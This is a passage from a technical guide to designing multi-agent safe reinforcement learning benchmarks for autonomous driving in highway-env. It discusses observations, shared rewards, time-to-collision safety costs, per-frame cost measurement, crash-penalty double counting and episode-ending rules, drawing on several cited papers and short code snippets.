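Adding a fifth controlled car nearly always removes the first from the road. The two start on the same arm, and the code removes any vehicle within 20 metres of a newly placed car, including controlled ones. The first car stays in the list of controlled cars but can't move, crash or arrive, so the episode can no longer end with every controlled car arriving. Anyone who wants more than four controlled cars at this junction has to rewrite the placement code.

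*Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic* (Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues, 2021) describes an early multi-agent adaptation of highway-env in which several learned cars join a motorway or make room for merging cars. The road is 520 metres long, and the 100-metre merging lane begins at 320 metres. Vehicles start at random among 12 points spread over the first 220 metres of the motorway and the slip road. Their starting positions vary by up to 1.5 metres, and their initial speeds range from 25 to 27 metres per second. The slip-road cars have to find a gap before their lane ends, so conflicts arise without specially chosen routes.

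### What each car observes

Chen and colleagues give each car the relative positions and speeds of up to five vehicles within 150 metres. They tried different limits and found that five worked best on a motorway with one through lane. When they added more through lanes, they raised the limit to eight.

highway-env's standard observation is also local, but by default it omits vehicles behind the car. On a single-agent motorway this does little harm, because background vehicles brake for the car in front. In a merge it can hide the car that matters. A motorway car slightly ahead of a merging car doesn't observe it and can't learn to speed up and open a gap, whereas the merging car does observe the motorway car. Setting `see_behind` to true corrects this.

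The observation also doesn't show whether a neighbour is a controlled or background vehicle, although the two may react differently when another car cuts in front of them. Rows are normally sorted by distance, so another learned car can appear in the second row at one step and the fourth at the next. A developer can add an identifying feature, but training a policy to rely on it assumes that real cars could tell each other's software apart.

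A shared observation gives every policy the positions of all the vehicles and perhaps their destinations, which highway-env can reveal through its `observe_intentions` option. This makes the task easier by reducing uncertainty about what the other vehicles will do, but it assumes constant, reliable communication between cars. A common compromise, used in MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, is to use the shared information only in training. Papers should state whether the policies acted on shared or local observations, since the crash rates aren't comparable.

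### Simultaneous and sequential decisions

With `MultiAgentAction`, all the cars choose before any of them moves. At the junction, two cars may both stop to let the other pass, then both set off a step later. Sequential decisions can break this symmetry. The first policy chooses an action, the program adds it to the second car's observation, and the second policy responds. The environment still receives both actions in one tuple, so the simulator doesn't need to change. Some later benchmarks assign fixed leader and follower roles in this way.

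Chen and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their policies choose actions simultaneously, five times a second, and a safety supervisor then checks them one car at a time. It first ranks the cars, giving higher priority to those on the merging lane, those near the end of that lane and those close behind another vehicle. Starting with the highest-ranked car, it predicts how all the nearby vehicles will move over the next few steps. If the car's path comes too close to another vehicle's, the supervisor replaces the car's action with the one that leaves the largest gap. It then moves to the next car, treating the earlier decisions as fixed. Checking every combination of five actions for six cars would mean 15,625 cases, whereas the sequential check took about 28 milliseconds in the densest traffic.

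In that traffic, the crash rate fell from 16% without the supervisor to zero when it predicted seven to nine steps ahead. At six steps the rate was 3%, because the supervisor detected some conflicts too late, and at twelve it was 5%, because the predictions were less reliable. The tests used three random seeds and 30 epochs, probably about 90 episodes in total. Zero crashes in 90 episodes is compatible with a true rate of around 3%. The supervisor also predicted the background vehicles with the same driver models that the simulator used to move them, apart from some added noise, which is an advantage it wouldn't have on a real road.

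The supervisor makes it hard for a benchmark to measure what the policy has learned. The training data include the replacement action but not the unsafe one that the policy proposed. A policy that regularly proposes steering into other cars can therefore finish with a perfect crash record. In dense traffic, Chen and colleagues' method had no crashes with the supervisor but crashed in 16% of tests without it. The best competing learning algorithm crashed in 18%, so most of the method's safety advantage came from the supervisor. A benchmark that allows a supervisor should log both the proposed and the executed action, and report how often they differ.

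### The mix of learned and background traffic

Chen and colleagues define three traffic levels. The easy level has one to three learned cars and one to three background vehicles, the medium level has two to four of each, and the hard level has four to six learned cars and three to five background vehicles. Some easy episodes contain only one learned car, so they aren't multi-agent. The numbers of learned cars and background vehicles rise together across levels, so when an algorithm does worse at the hard level, the results don't show whether the cause is more learning agents or heavier traffic.

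It is better to vary the number of learned vehicles separately from traffic density. *A Differentiated Reward Method for Reinforcement Learning based Multi-Vehicle Cooperative Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) reports tests with different shares of autonomous vehicles, which is closer to what a benchmark needs. If the total stays at eight vehicles while the number under learned control rises from two to four to eight, density does not explain a change in results.

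Background vehicles make training more stable because their rules don't change, but they also cause problems. In Chen and colleagues' simulator, background vehicles on the slip road follow a lane-changing rule that doesn't account for where the lane ends, and they sometimes cause unexpected delays. At the highway-env junction, background vehicles sometimes crash into each other and block the way. The Farama Foundation advises expecting the controlled car to wait until the episode runs out. With two learned cars, both policies then get a low reward for a blockage that neither caused.

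Setting `spawn_probability` to 0 stops new background vehicles from appearing at the junction during the episode, and setting `initial_vehicle_count` to 1 removes the random ones at the start. The code still adds one "challenger" vehicle on a random arm. If it starts on the same arm as one of the two controlled cars, the 20-metre rule almost always removes it, so about half the episodes contain one background vehicle and the rest contain none.

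With no background traffic, every crash between vehicles involves two learned cars, which makes the results easier to interpret. But the documented loop, like Chen and colleagues' method, uses one set of network parameters for all the learned cars, so each car trains only with copies of itself. The copies can learn a convention, such as the car from the west always going first, and crash when they meet a driver who doesn't follow it. Including some background vehicles or separately trained policies helps reveal this problem.

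### When one car finishes first

By default, a crash by any controlled car ends the episode for all cars, so the junction environment doesn't have to handle wrecks. Chen and colleagues' environment also ends the episode after any such crash. When vehicles arrive, the junction environment removes background vehicles near the end of an exit road but keeps controlled ones, which go on taking actions and collecting rewards.

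When two cars share the average of their rewards, the policy can learn to keep the second car from finishing. A car that has arrived receives a reward of 1 at every step until the episode ends. Suppose the first car arrives at step 9 of 13 and the second could arrive at step 10. If the second car arrives then, the average reward for that step is 1 and the episode ends. If it stops in the road instead, it earns 0 while the first car keeps earning 1, so the average is 0.5 for each of the four remaining steps, or 2 in total.

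The arrival reward also replaces the crash penalty, so a car that collides after driving 25 metres down the exit road gets 1 instead of −5. The wrapper can fix both faults by giving the arrival reward only once and reporting crashes separately.

If an episode continues after one car arrives or crashes, developers have to decide what happens to that car. They can remove it, which clears the road for the remaining cars and ends the removed car's data at that point. This suits arrivals, but after a crash it trains the other policies in a simulation where wrecks disappear. With a shared reward, a crash may even help the team by taking a slow car out of the queue.

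Leaving a crashed car in place as an obstacle is more realistic, since the others have to learn to stop or drive around it. It also means one mistake can cause several more costs. If the wreck blocks the junction, the cars behind it lose reward even though they didn't cause the crash, and if the simulator keeps reporting contact, it can add a cost for the same crash at every step. Leaving a car in place after it reaches its destination is usually a poor choice, because it sits where the next car needs to go.

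Replacing the finished car with a new one keeps the traffic density constant and produces more data per episode. The new car needs its own ID, or the algorithm will treat the old car's crash and the new car's first metres as one trip and credit or blame actions for outcomes they didn't affect. RLlib allows the number of agents to change during an episode, but highway-env ties actions and observations to particular cars at reset, so the developer must call `define_spaces` again after each replacement. Replacement also makes a cost limit per episode harder to interpret, because one slot may hold two cars over one episode and six over another.

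Masking solves a separate problem, which is what to do with the data. Many training programs store experience in arrays of fixed size, with a place for every car at every step. After a car has finished, its places contain meaningless entries. The program multiplies these by zero when it computes the training loss:

$$L=\frac{\sum_t\sum_i m_t^i\,\ell_t^i}{\sum_t\sum_i m_t^i},$$

where $\ell_t^i$ is the loss from car $i$ at step $t$, and $m_t^i$ is 1 while the car is active and 0 afterwards. Dividing by the number of active entries matters. If the program divides by the size of the whole array, episodes in which cars finish early count for less.

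The mask has to stay at 1 on the step when the car finishes. If the program builds the mask from the done flags returned by that same step, it removes the step that contains the crash. A constrained algorithm would then train on data missing most of the collisions.

Even with a correct mask, a car's data can miss a crash that the car caused. Suppose the first car cuts across the second and leaves the junction, and the second swerves into a third car two seconds later. The first car's data ended before the crash, so its policy never learns that it caused the crash. Keeping a departed car's record open for a few more steps would catch some of these cases, but would also penalize it for some accidents it had no part in.

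### Shared and individual rewards

A shared reward encourages cars to help each other, but makes it hard to work out how much each policy contributed to the result. Individual rewards make the effect of each car's actions much clearer, but a car on the motorway then gets no reward for making room for one joining from the slip road.

Chen and colleagues use a compromise. Each car's training reward is the average over itself and its neighbours,

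$$\bar r_{i,t}=\frac{1}{|\nu_i|}\sum_{j\in\nu_i}r_{j,t},$$

where $\nu_i$ is the set containing car $i$ and its neighbours. Their crash penalty is 200. Suppose one of six learned cars crashes and the other rewards are close to zero. An average over all six gives every car about −33, including those far away. If the crashed car has one learned neighbour, which has no others, the local average gives those two −100 each and leaves the rest alone.

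In the experiments, the average over all cars worked reasonably well in easy and medium traffic. In hard traffic, with four to six learned cars, it failed, with the evaluation reward staying below zero, while the local average still worked. This is decent evidence that reward sharing matters more as the number of learned cars grows, although it comes from one scenario and three random seeds.

Chen and colleagues also varied the crash penalty in medium traffic. At a weight of 10, the crash rate was 10% and the average speed was 24.8 metres per second. At 100, there were no crashes and the speed was 24.1. Raising the weight to 10,000 had no effect except to reduce the speed to 23.6. They chose 200 as a reasonable balance between safety and speed after trying several values and looking at the crashes. A cost limit and a Lagrange multiplier are meant to replace this manual search.

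Researchers still build crash penalties into the reward. *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control* (Huang, 2027), which appeared in July 2026, trains two, three, five or seven controlled vehicles in highway-env. The controlled vehicles start close together on a motorway and steer around one or two oncoming vehicles. Each controlled vehicle's reward combines a collision penalty with terms for efficiency and staying in formation, and the team reward is the sum of these individual rewards.

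Huang's method, SAFE, tries to recover each car's contribution from this sum. A network estimates the team's future reward for the actions the cars took, then repeats the estimate with one car's action replaced by one it took earlier. The difference between the two estimates indicates how much the car's choice helped or harmed the team. The table compares SAFE's collision rates with those of QMIX, which combines separate value estimates for each agent into a team estimate, and MAPPO, the unconstrained version of MAPPO-Lagrangian.

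| Controlled vehicles | Oncoming vehicles | SAFE | QMIX | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.9% | 4.8% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 2 | 6.7% | 75.9% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 2 | 8.2% | 98.1% | 100% |
| 7 | 2 | 9.1% | 50.0% | 29.3% |

SAFE has the lowest rate in every row, but the comparison isn't entirely even. SAFE steers continuously, while the methods built for discrete actions choose among five manoeuvres, such as changing lane, which are too coarse for cars this close together. SAFE still did best when Huang compared it with continuous-steering alternatives in the three-car task. The other methods' seven-car figures mean very little. Huang attributes their apparent improvement to chance, since none had learned a stable policy.

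The table is hard to use as a safety result. Huang doesn't state the weight of the collision penalty and refers readers to the simulator's documentation, but highway-env's motorway reward has no formation term. The set-up doesn't define an acceptable collision rate, so the 9.1% rate with seven cars can only be compared with other methods' figures. The rate also combines collisions between two controlled vehicles with collisions between a controlled vehicle and oncoming traffic, so it doesn't show whether the learned cars failed to coordinate with each other or to avoid oncoming traffic.

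## Defining the safety cost at each step

When several cars are under learned control, the developer has to decide what counts as danger and what cost to assign each instance. An event cost applies when something specific has happened, such as a collision. A graded cost rises as a situation becomes more dangerous, even if the cars never touch. A rule-based cost applies when a car breaks a traffic rule. Most benchmarks need more than one of these, because a policy can usually keep a single cost low while doing something dangerous that the cost doesn't cover.

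### Events, graded danger and broken rules

The simplest event cost is 1 at any step when a car hits something or leaves the road, and 0 otherwise. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, uses binary costs like this for hitting solid obstacles and for leaving a permitted region. If only crashes have a cost and each one ends the episode, the average cost is easy to interpret as a crash rate.

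An event cost is zero for risky driving that doesn't end in the event. A car that follows another at one metre without crashing has the same cost as a car that keeps thirty metres back. A policy can therefore tailgate and cut in without incurring a cost as long as other drivers brake, which works well against background vehicles whose rules make them brake. The cost also doesn't depend on severity, so slowing down before an unavoidable crash doesn't reduce it. Crashes also become rare as training goes on, and a policy that crashes once in 200 episodes gives the algorithm only one non-zero cost to learn from.

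Graded costs provide more information. For example, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving*, give a single learning car a following-distance cost of

$$5\left(1-\tanh\frac{x}{0.5\,v}\right),$$

where $x$ is the distance to the vehicle ahead in metres and $v$ is the car's own speed in metres per second. At 20 metres per second, the cost is about 0.2 at a distance of 20 metres and 2.7 at 5 metres. Similar terms cover the space around the car and the distance to the nearer boundary.

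This kind of curve never reaches zero, and the boundary term applies wherever the car drives, so no policy can meet the limit of zero that Zhang and colleagues set on the expected total cost. A cost that is exactly zero in safe states avoids this problem. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses one that stays at zero inside a learned set of safe states, rises continuously once the car leaves the set and stops rising at 1. Unlike a binary cost, it distinguishes slight violations from severe ones, but the benchmark then depends on how well the set was learned.

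The relative size of the costs also matters. Zhang and colleagues add penalties of 100 for a collision and 400 for leaving the driving area, so a car that has to choose between the two gets a smaller penalty for hitting another vehicle. That might suit a road beside a cliff, but on most roads driving onto the verge is the better choice.

Rule-based costs cover behaviour such as speeding, crossing into the oncoming lane or running a red light. They can penalise bad habits long before an accident, but they miss dangerous driving that is legal. For example, a car can obey the speed limit in fog and still hit the vehicle in front. Rules can also conflict with safety, since a car that crosses a solid line to avoid a pedestrian receives the same cost as one that crosses it to overtake.

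Binary rule costs are easy to exploit. In *CRAX*, the velocity cost is the same however far the agent exceeds the speed limit. If a car may speed for five steps per episode, a policy rewarded for arriving early does best by driving as fast as it can for those five steps. A cost that grows with the excess removes this incentive. But writing such a function for every rule and exception is tedious and error-prone, so Wang and colleagues learned costs from rules written in ordinary language.

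### The time-to-collision cost

Time to collision is the most common starting point for a graded cost. If two cars are 12 metres apart and the gap is closing at 6 metres per second, they will touch in 2 seconds unless one of them changes speed or direction. A developer can turn this into a cost by choosing a time threshold $\tau$ and charging for the shortfall:

$$\max(0,\ \tau-\mathrm{TTC}).$$

The cost is zero if the time to collision is at least $\tau$, and rises steadily to $\tau$ as it approaches zero. To leave out cars that are too far apart to interact, the developer adds a distance threshold $d_{\text{safe}}$. Multiplying by a weight $\alpha$ and adding up all the pairs gives

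$$c_t=\alpha\sum_{i<j}\mathbb{I}\big[d_{ij,t}\le d_{\text{safe}}\big]\,\max\big(0,\ \tau-\mathrm{TTC}_{ij,t}\big),$$

where $d_{ij,t}$ is the distance between cars $i$ and $j$ at step $t$, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The condition $i<j$ makes the sum count each pair once. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use this cost at a highway-env junction, with a small weight that keeps it on a similar scale to the reward. Changing the weight changes the units of the cost, so the cost limit has to change with it.

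The table gives three illustrative pairs, with thresholds of 20 metres and 4 seconds and a weight of 1.

| Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 6 m/s | 2 s | 2 |
| 15 m | 3 m/s | 5 s | 0 |
| 25 m | 10 m/s | 2.5 s | 0 |

The second pair has enough time. The third pair doesn't, but it is outside the distance threshold, so its cost stays at 0 until its gap shrinks to 20 metres, then jumps to 2. The two thresholds coincide only at a closing speed of 5 metres per second, where a gap of 20 metres takes exactly 4 seconds to close. At higher closing speeds, the distance threshold delays the cost. A developer who moves these settings from a slow junction to a motorway with closing speeds of up to 15 metres per second should raise the distance threshold to at least 60 metres.

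Time to collision also misses small gaps between cars moving at the same speed. If two cars travel at 20 metres per second, two metres apart, the gap isn't closing, so the time to collision is infinite and the cost is zero. A policy can also reach this position without incurring any cost, because at a closing speed of 0.5 metres per second, the time to collision doesn't fall below 4 seconds until the gap is under 2 metres. The following-distance cost of Zhang and colleagues does penalise the small gap, because it uses the car's own speed instead of the closing speed, so the two costs work well together.

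More generally, a cost that assumes both cars will keep their present speed and direction gives a short-sighted warning. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) compares policies trained with different safety penalties in the reward. Policies penalised for short time to collision and for getting close to a lane boundary had 0.86 collisions per kilometre on the paper's own map. Policies trained with a penalty based on a safety condition that looks further ahead had 0.05, at a similar traffic throughput. A one-step version of the second penalty still gave 0.71, which suggests that the longer horizon made the difference. The paper used these penalties as reward terms rather than constrained costs, but a constrained algorithm would receive the same short-sighted warning.

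### Crossing paths and near misses

On a straight road, the gap divided by the closing speed is a reasonable measure of time to collision, but at a junction it can predict a collision that won't happen. Suppose one car is 12 metres south of the crossing point, heading north, and another is 3 metres west of it, heading east, both at 6 metres per second. The distance between their centres is about 12.4 metres and is shrinking at about 7.3 metres per second, so this method gives a time to collision of 1.7 seconds and a cost of 2.3.

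But if both cars are 5 metres long and 2 metres wide, they don't touch. The eastbound car leaves the other's path after about 1.1 seconds, and the northbound car gets there after about 1.4. A calculation that moves the two rectangles forward and checks for overlap gives an infinite time to collision and a cost of zero.

Neither answer is very good, because the first implies a collision course that doesn't exist and the second assigns no cost to a near miss of a third of a second. For a junction, the developer could instead base the cost on the time between one car leaving the shared area and the other entering it, and apply it only when that time falls below a threshold. A paper should at least explain how it computes time to collision for crossing paths, because here the choice changes the cost from 2.3 to zero.

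How the cost rises as the time to collision falls also matters. In a highway-env merging task, *CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) gives each car a cost that combines a collision cost with the inverse of the time to collision for the nearest vehicle in front and the nearest behind. The table compares this inverse with the number of seconds by which the time to collision falls below 4 seconds, leaving out all weights.

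| Time to collision | Shortfall cost | Inverse cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 s | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 s | 3.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 s | 3.9 | 10 |

Two steps at 2 seconds are worse than one step at 0.1 seconds under the shortfall cost, whereas under the inverse cost, twenty steps at 2 seconds equal one at 0.1 seconds. The inverse cost therefore concentrates on the last moments before a crash, which fits most people's idea of danger better, but it makes the total depend heavily on a few extreme steps.

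Teng and colleagues cap the time to collision before taking the inverse, so any approaching neighbour produces a minimum cost. With a cap of 10 seconds, for example, the cost is at least 0.1 even if the neighbour is 100 metres away and closing very slowly. The cost falls to zero only when the gap stops closing. Subtracting the inverse of the cap would make the cost start from zero.

A graded cost shouldn't replace the collision cost. Under the shortfall formula, a sudden crash that ends the episode might add less than 4, while a cautious car that spends five steps in slow traffic at 2 seconds accumulates 10. A policy trained only on this cost might do better by crashing early. Adding a separate collision cost, as Teng and colleagues do, fixes this if its weight is large enough.

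### Which car pays

The shortfall formula gives one total for all the cars, but an algorithm with individual limits needs a separate cost for each car. The simplest rule assigns the full cost of each pair to both cars. In the first example pair, each car gets a cost of 2, so adding the individual costs gives a team cost of 4. If the team total is meant to equal the sum over pairs, the rule should assign each car half of the pair's cost.

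Zhu and colleagues define the team cost as the sum of the agents' costs, but their junction formula already sums over all pairs of cars. Someone who rebuilds the environment, gives that total to each car and then sums over the cars will mistakenly multiply the team cost by the number of cars.

The number of pairs also grows quickly, since $n$ cars form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Two cars form 1 pair, and five form 10. If every pair averages a cost of 0.5 per episode, the team total rises from 0.5 with two cars to 5 with five, although no pair behaves any worse. A fixed team limit of 1 therefore becomes much stricter as cars are added. In practice, the total usually grows more slowly because many pairs are outside the distance threshold.

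Dividing by the number of pairs keeps the scale constant but dilutes the cost of a dangerous pair. If one pair out of ten has a cost of 2 and the others have none, the average is 0.2. Individual costs avoid most of this problem, although each car's number of possible partners still rises from one to four. Teng and colleagues count only the nearest vehicle in front and behind, so each car's cost includes at most two neighbours, however dense the traffic.

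The safety cost also has to account for background vehicles. Two controlled cars and three background vehicles form ten pairs. Three of those pairs contain only background vehicles and should not count toward any policy's cost. Six contain one controlled car, and the full cost of each can be assigned to that car. If these six are left out, as they would be in a sum over controlled cars, the policies learn to be careful only around each other.

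Some developers may prefer to assign the cost only to the car at fault. In a rear-end collision, the obvious rule assigns it to the following car, but a policy can exploit this by cutting in front of another car and braking hard. Assigning a cost to both cars removes that incentive, but it also penalizes some cars for situations they did little to create. In *CARGO*, for instance, a car driving at a steady speed incurs a cost when a faster one approaches from behind, and it can lower that cost by speeding up.

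A deeper problem with working out fault by changing one car's action at a time is that the shares may not add up to the total cost. Suppose two cars both enter a junction and crash, with a cost of 1. If either had waited, there would have been no crash, so each appears responsible for the whole cost and the shares add up to 2. If we instead start with both cars waiting, sending only one into the junction causes no crash, so each appears responsible for nothing. Zhu and colleagues measure this discrepancy as the joint effect of several actions minus the sum of their separate effects, which is 1 in the second calculation. No rule based on one car at a time can divide such a cost correctly from both starting points.

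Teng and colleagues separate the cost that a car incurs from the risk it could have avoided. Their algorithm simulates eight futures for each of the car's five possible actions and averages the two highest costs to predict that action's risk. It then compares the risk of the action the car took with the average risk under a safer version of its policy. If the action has a predicted risk of 6 and the safer policy averages 2, the car is responsible for 4. If every action has a risk of 6, the car is responsible for 0, even if it then crashes.

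To test this, they replaced the individual responsibility scores with equal ones, so the algorithm required the same correction from every car. The costs and limits stayed the same. In the densest traffic, the crash rate changed little, from 4.7% with individual scores to 6.7% with equal ones. Speed and success changed more. Average speed fell from 22.0 to 13.9 metres per second, and the success rate, the share of episodes in which every car from the slip road merged and no collision occurred, fell from 31% to 13%. Equal scores seem to have made all the cars drive more cautiously. In medium traffic, the success rate was almost the same under both rules, at 51% and 50%, although speed again fell sharply.

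This is a reason to use responsibility scores inside an algorithm, but not necessarily in a benchmark's cost. The scores come from learned models, so errors in those models would change the cost. It is better for the simulator to compute the cost with a simple published rule and record which vehicles were involved in each event, so that researchers can apply other attribution rules to the same data.

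### Danger between two decisions

By default, each policy step in highway-env lasts one second and contains 15 physics frames. The Farama Foundation code computes the reward and `info` only once per step, from the final positions. A cost computed at the same point leaves out the other 14 frames. It usually still counts collisions, because a crashed car keeps its `crashed` flag, but it can omit a near miss from earlier in the step.

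Suppose a car is finishing overtaking while another approaches in the opposite lane. At the moment of decision, the cars are 22 metres apart and closing at 24 metres per second. The cost is zero because they are outside the 20-metre threshold. The overtaking car is back in its own lane by the tenth frame, and one second after the decision the two cars are safely side by side, so the cost is zero again. But from the second frame to the ninth, they were on a collision course within 20 metres of each other, and by the ninth they had only about 0.3 seconds left before a collision.

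The cost for this policy step depends on how the developer combines the frames.

| Method | Cost of this step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Last frame | 0 | Misses danger that has passed |
| Maximum over frames | 3.7 | Ignores how long the danger lasted |
| Sum over frames | 27.6 | Doubles if the simulator runs twice as many frames per second |
| Sum multiplied by frame length | 1.8 | Makes very brief danger look minor |

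The last method, which measures danger over time, suits graded costs because changing the frame rate hardly alters the total. Taking the maximum suits collisions, because two cars that stay in contact for six frames have crashed only once.

Making decisions more often shortens the gaps between cost checks. The learned cars in *CARGO* decide five times a second, so a danger goes undetected only if it appears and passes within 0.2 seconds. But if the environment adds the last-frame cost at each decision, a danger that lasts one second is counted five times, instead of once as it would be with one decision per second. A cost limit chosen for that slower setting would be about five times too strict.

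An ordinary wrapper can't measure the frames, because it receives only what `step` returns. It can, however, attach itself to the function that advances the road by one frame:

```
class FrameCost(gym.Wrapper):
    def reset(self, **kwargs):
        obs, info = self.env.reset(**kwargs)
        base = self.env.unwrapped
        advance = base.road.step

        def advance_and_measure(dt):
            advance(dt)
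            self.total = self.total + dt * danger(base)

        base.road.step = advance_and_measure
        return obs, info

    def step(self, actions):
        self.total = 0.0
        obs, reward, ended, timed_out, info = self.env.step(actions)
        info["cost"] = self.total
        return obs, reward, ended, timed_out, info
```

The developer writes the `danger` function, which should return a NumPy array with one graded cost for each controlled vehicle. This version assumes the environment builds a new road at every reset, as the junction environment does. In an environment that reuses the road, the measurements would accumulate across episodes.

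### Removing the crash penalty from the reward

If the environment reports collisions as a cost but keeps the collision penalty in the reward, each collision counts twice. At the highway-env junction, a crash subtracts 5 from the reward. If the cost of a crash is 1 and the Lagrange multiplier is 3, the crash has a total weight of 8. Even if the multiplier falls to zero, the weight is still 5. The policy may therefore stay more cautious than the cost limit requires, and the multiplier no longer shows the full weight needed to meet the limit.

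At the junction, one setting removes the penalty:

```
config["collision_reward"] = 0
```

The same setting also changes the reward for ordinary driving on the motorway, because the reward there is rescaled with the collision penalty as the bottom of its range. With a penalty of 0, the reward for a slow car in the leftmost lane drops from about 0.67 per step to 0. The developer can avoid this by turning off `normalize_reward` or choosing the scale by hand.

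*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) sets the collision coefficient to zero in a single-agent highway-env task, to imitate a driver who doesn't care about safety. Collisions still end the episode, so a crash can reduce the return by cutting off future rewards. Zhang and colleagues, for example, give their car a reward of 12 for every step it survives. If a collision ends the episode 100 steps early, the car loses 1,200 in undiscounted survival reward, twelve times the explicit collision penalty. Setting the coefficient to zero removes only the explicit double count. Removing the hidden one requires a further change to the reward or a change to the rule that ends the episode.

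Researchers may want to keep the explicit penalty so that they can compare their results with published scores from the unmodified environment. They may also need it for a fair comparison with algorithms that ignore the cost. Without the penalty, little in the reward discourages an unconstrained algorithm from crashing, so almost any constrained method will look good beside it.

Teng and colleagues count collisions in both the reward and the cost, and the reward also includes a term for the gap to the vehicle in front, which overlaps with the time-to-collision cost. This lets the unconstrained algorithms learn to avoid crashes from the reward, but it makes it harder to see how much the cost contributes. In light traffic, MAPPO, which doesn't use the cost, crashed in 11% of tests, while a version of *CARGO* that used MAPPO-Lagrangian to enforce the cost limits crashed in 23%. Since both received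 a collision penalty through the reward, a low crash rate in this environment is weak evidence that a constraint was working. The clearest solution is to run the main comparison without the penalty and add an unconstrained baseline trained with the penalty.

Double counting isn't a problem if the reward and the cost measure different things. For example, a benchmark could keep a collision penalty in the reward and constrain only the time spent speeding. Its paper should then avoid describing the constraint as a limit on crashes.

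### Separating events, costs and constraints

If one function detects a crash, assigns it a cost and compares the total with a limit, changing any of these steps means rewriting the function. *MASA Safe RL* (Goodall, Adalat and colleagues, 2025) offers a cleaner design. MASA is an early-stage library for single-agent and multi-agent safe learning, built on the Gymnasium interface.

MASA Safe RL's tutorial *Labels, Costs, and Infos* divides the safety calculation into stages. A labelling function takes an observation and returns a set of words describing it. A cost function turns the set into a number, and a constraint monitor tracks the result. The tutorial uses a grid in which blue squares are unsafe. After four moves down, the agent reaches a blue square and the label set becomes `{"blue"}`. The cost function returns 1, and because the cost limit is 0, the monitor records a violation. The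 labels and the monitor's values appear in separate entries of `info`.

For driving, the labels might be `collision`, `off_road` and `short_ttc`. A developer could then write two cost functions for the same environment:

```
def crashes_only(labels):
    return float("collision" in labels)

def crashes_and_danger(labels):
    return 10.0 * ("collision" in labels) + 1.0 * ("short_ttc" in labels)
```

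Neither requires changing the simulator, and a researcher who disagrees with the weights can apply different ones to saved labels without rerunning the simulation.

The monitor can also keep a record of earlier steps, which some traffic rules require. A car may enter a junction with a stop sign only if it has already stopped, so a single snapshot can't show whether it broke the rule. MASA Safe RL's *Constraints* covers limits on total cost, rules about the order of events, limits on the probability of a violation, and tasks in which the agent must reach a goal while avoiding unsafe states. It also includes a constraint type based on a logic for multi-agent systems.

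The design needs some adaptation for a driving benchmark. A label is either present or absent, so it can't record a time to collision of 1.3 seconds. The developer can use several labels, such as `ttc_below_4` and `ttc_below_2`, or pass the graded cost separately. The labelling function should use the simulator's full state, because a car's observation may leave out the vehicle behind it. The standard wrapper updates one monitor from one set of labels, so a benchmark that gives each controlled vehicle its own cost limit also needs a set of labels and a monitor for each one.

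The wrapper raises an error if the environment doesn't have MASA's labelling layer or if the labels have the wrong type. But if `info` has no `labels` entry, the wrapper substitutes an empty set, for which an ordinary cost function returns zero. Developers should therefore check the labels as well as the cost when they stage the audit's deliberate collisions.

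## Ending episodes and setting cost limits

Suppose a collision adds a cost of 5 and ends the episode. A policy that crashes in 10% of episodes then has an expected cost of 0.5 per episode, before any discounting. If the episode instead continues after a crash, and the environment adds a cost of 5 at every step while the car sits wrecked, a crash that leaves 20 such steps adds 100, and the same policy has an expected cost of 10. The policy would meet a cost limit of 1 in the first case but exceed it in the second, so a developer has to decide how episodes end before choosing a limit.

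### After the first crash

When an episode has several vehicles controlled by learned policies, the first crash can end it for all of them, end it only for the crashed vehicle, or let them all continue. Suppose one of them hits a background vehicle at step 20 of a 50-step episode and stops in the road. If the wreck stays there, a second controlled vehicle runs into it at step 30.

| Ending rule | Charging rule | Total cost |
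|---|---|---|
| Ends for every car | 5 per crashed car | 5 |
| Ends for the crashed car, and the simulator removes it | 5 per crashed car | 5 |
| Ends for the crashed car, but the wreck stays | 5 per crashed car | 10 |
| Continues for every car | 5 per crashed car | 10 |
| Continues for every car | 5 per car at every step after its crash begins | 260 |

The last row is easy to produce by accident. In highway-env, a cost function that reads the persistent `crashed` flag at each step charges for the same crash until the episode ends. Comparing the flag with its previous value fixes this:

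```
cost = [5.0 * (car.crashed and not before)
        for car, before in zip(cars, crashed_before)]
crashed_before = [car.crashed for car in cars]
```

The list `crashed_before` has to go back to all false at each reset.

MetaDrive has a milder version of the problem. Its equivalent of the MetaUrban page shows a cost function that adds 1 for each step the crash flag is on, so a flag that stays on for ten steps adds 10. The page suggests adding up these crashes to count how many cars a vehicle hit, but the total is right only if each contact lasts one step.

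Repeated charges make sense for a cost that measures time, such as time spent on the wrong side of the road. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a running total suits quantities like fuel or total exposure. But a collision is a single event, and its severity has little to do with how many steps are left afterwards.

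### What an early ending hides

By default, MetaDrive ends a car's episode when it crashes. Its safe-learning environment, `SafeMetaDriveEnv`, lets the car drive on after hitting a vehicle or an object. The developers wanted to study very dangerous roads, where they say ending episodes frequently would make training too hard.

If a crash ends the episode, a policy that always crashes at the first junction gets no practice at the second. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) call this limited state visitation in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, but their experiments mostly favour early endings. In a car-navigation task with a cost limit of 50, ending the episode at the first cost led to lower cost and higher reward than letting it continue and showing the policy how much of the limit remained. Three simulated walking robots learned to walk only when a fall ended the episode. However,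 Sun and colleagues used a special network to help the policy cope with unfamiliar states, so an ordinary algorithm might do worse. The walking robots also didn't need to practise what to do after a fall, whereas other drivers do need to practise stopping behind a wreck.

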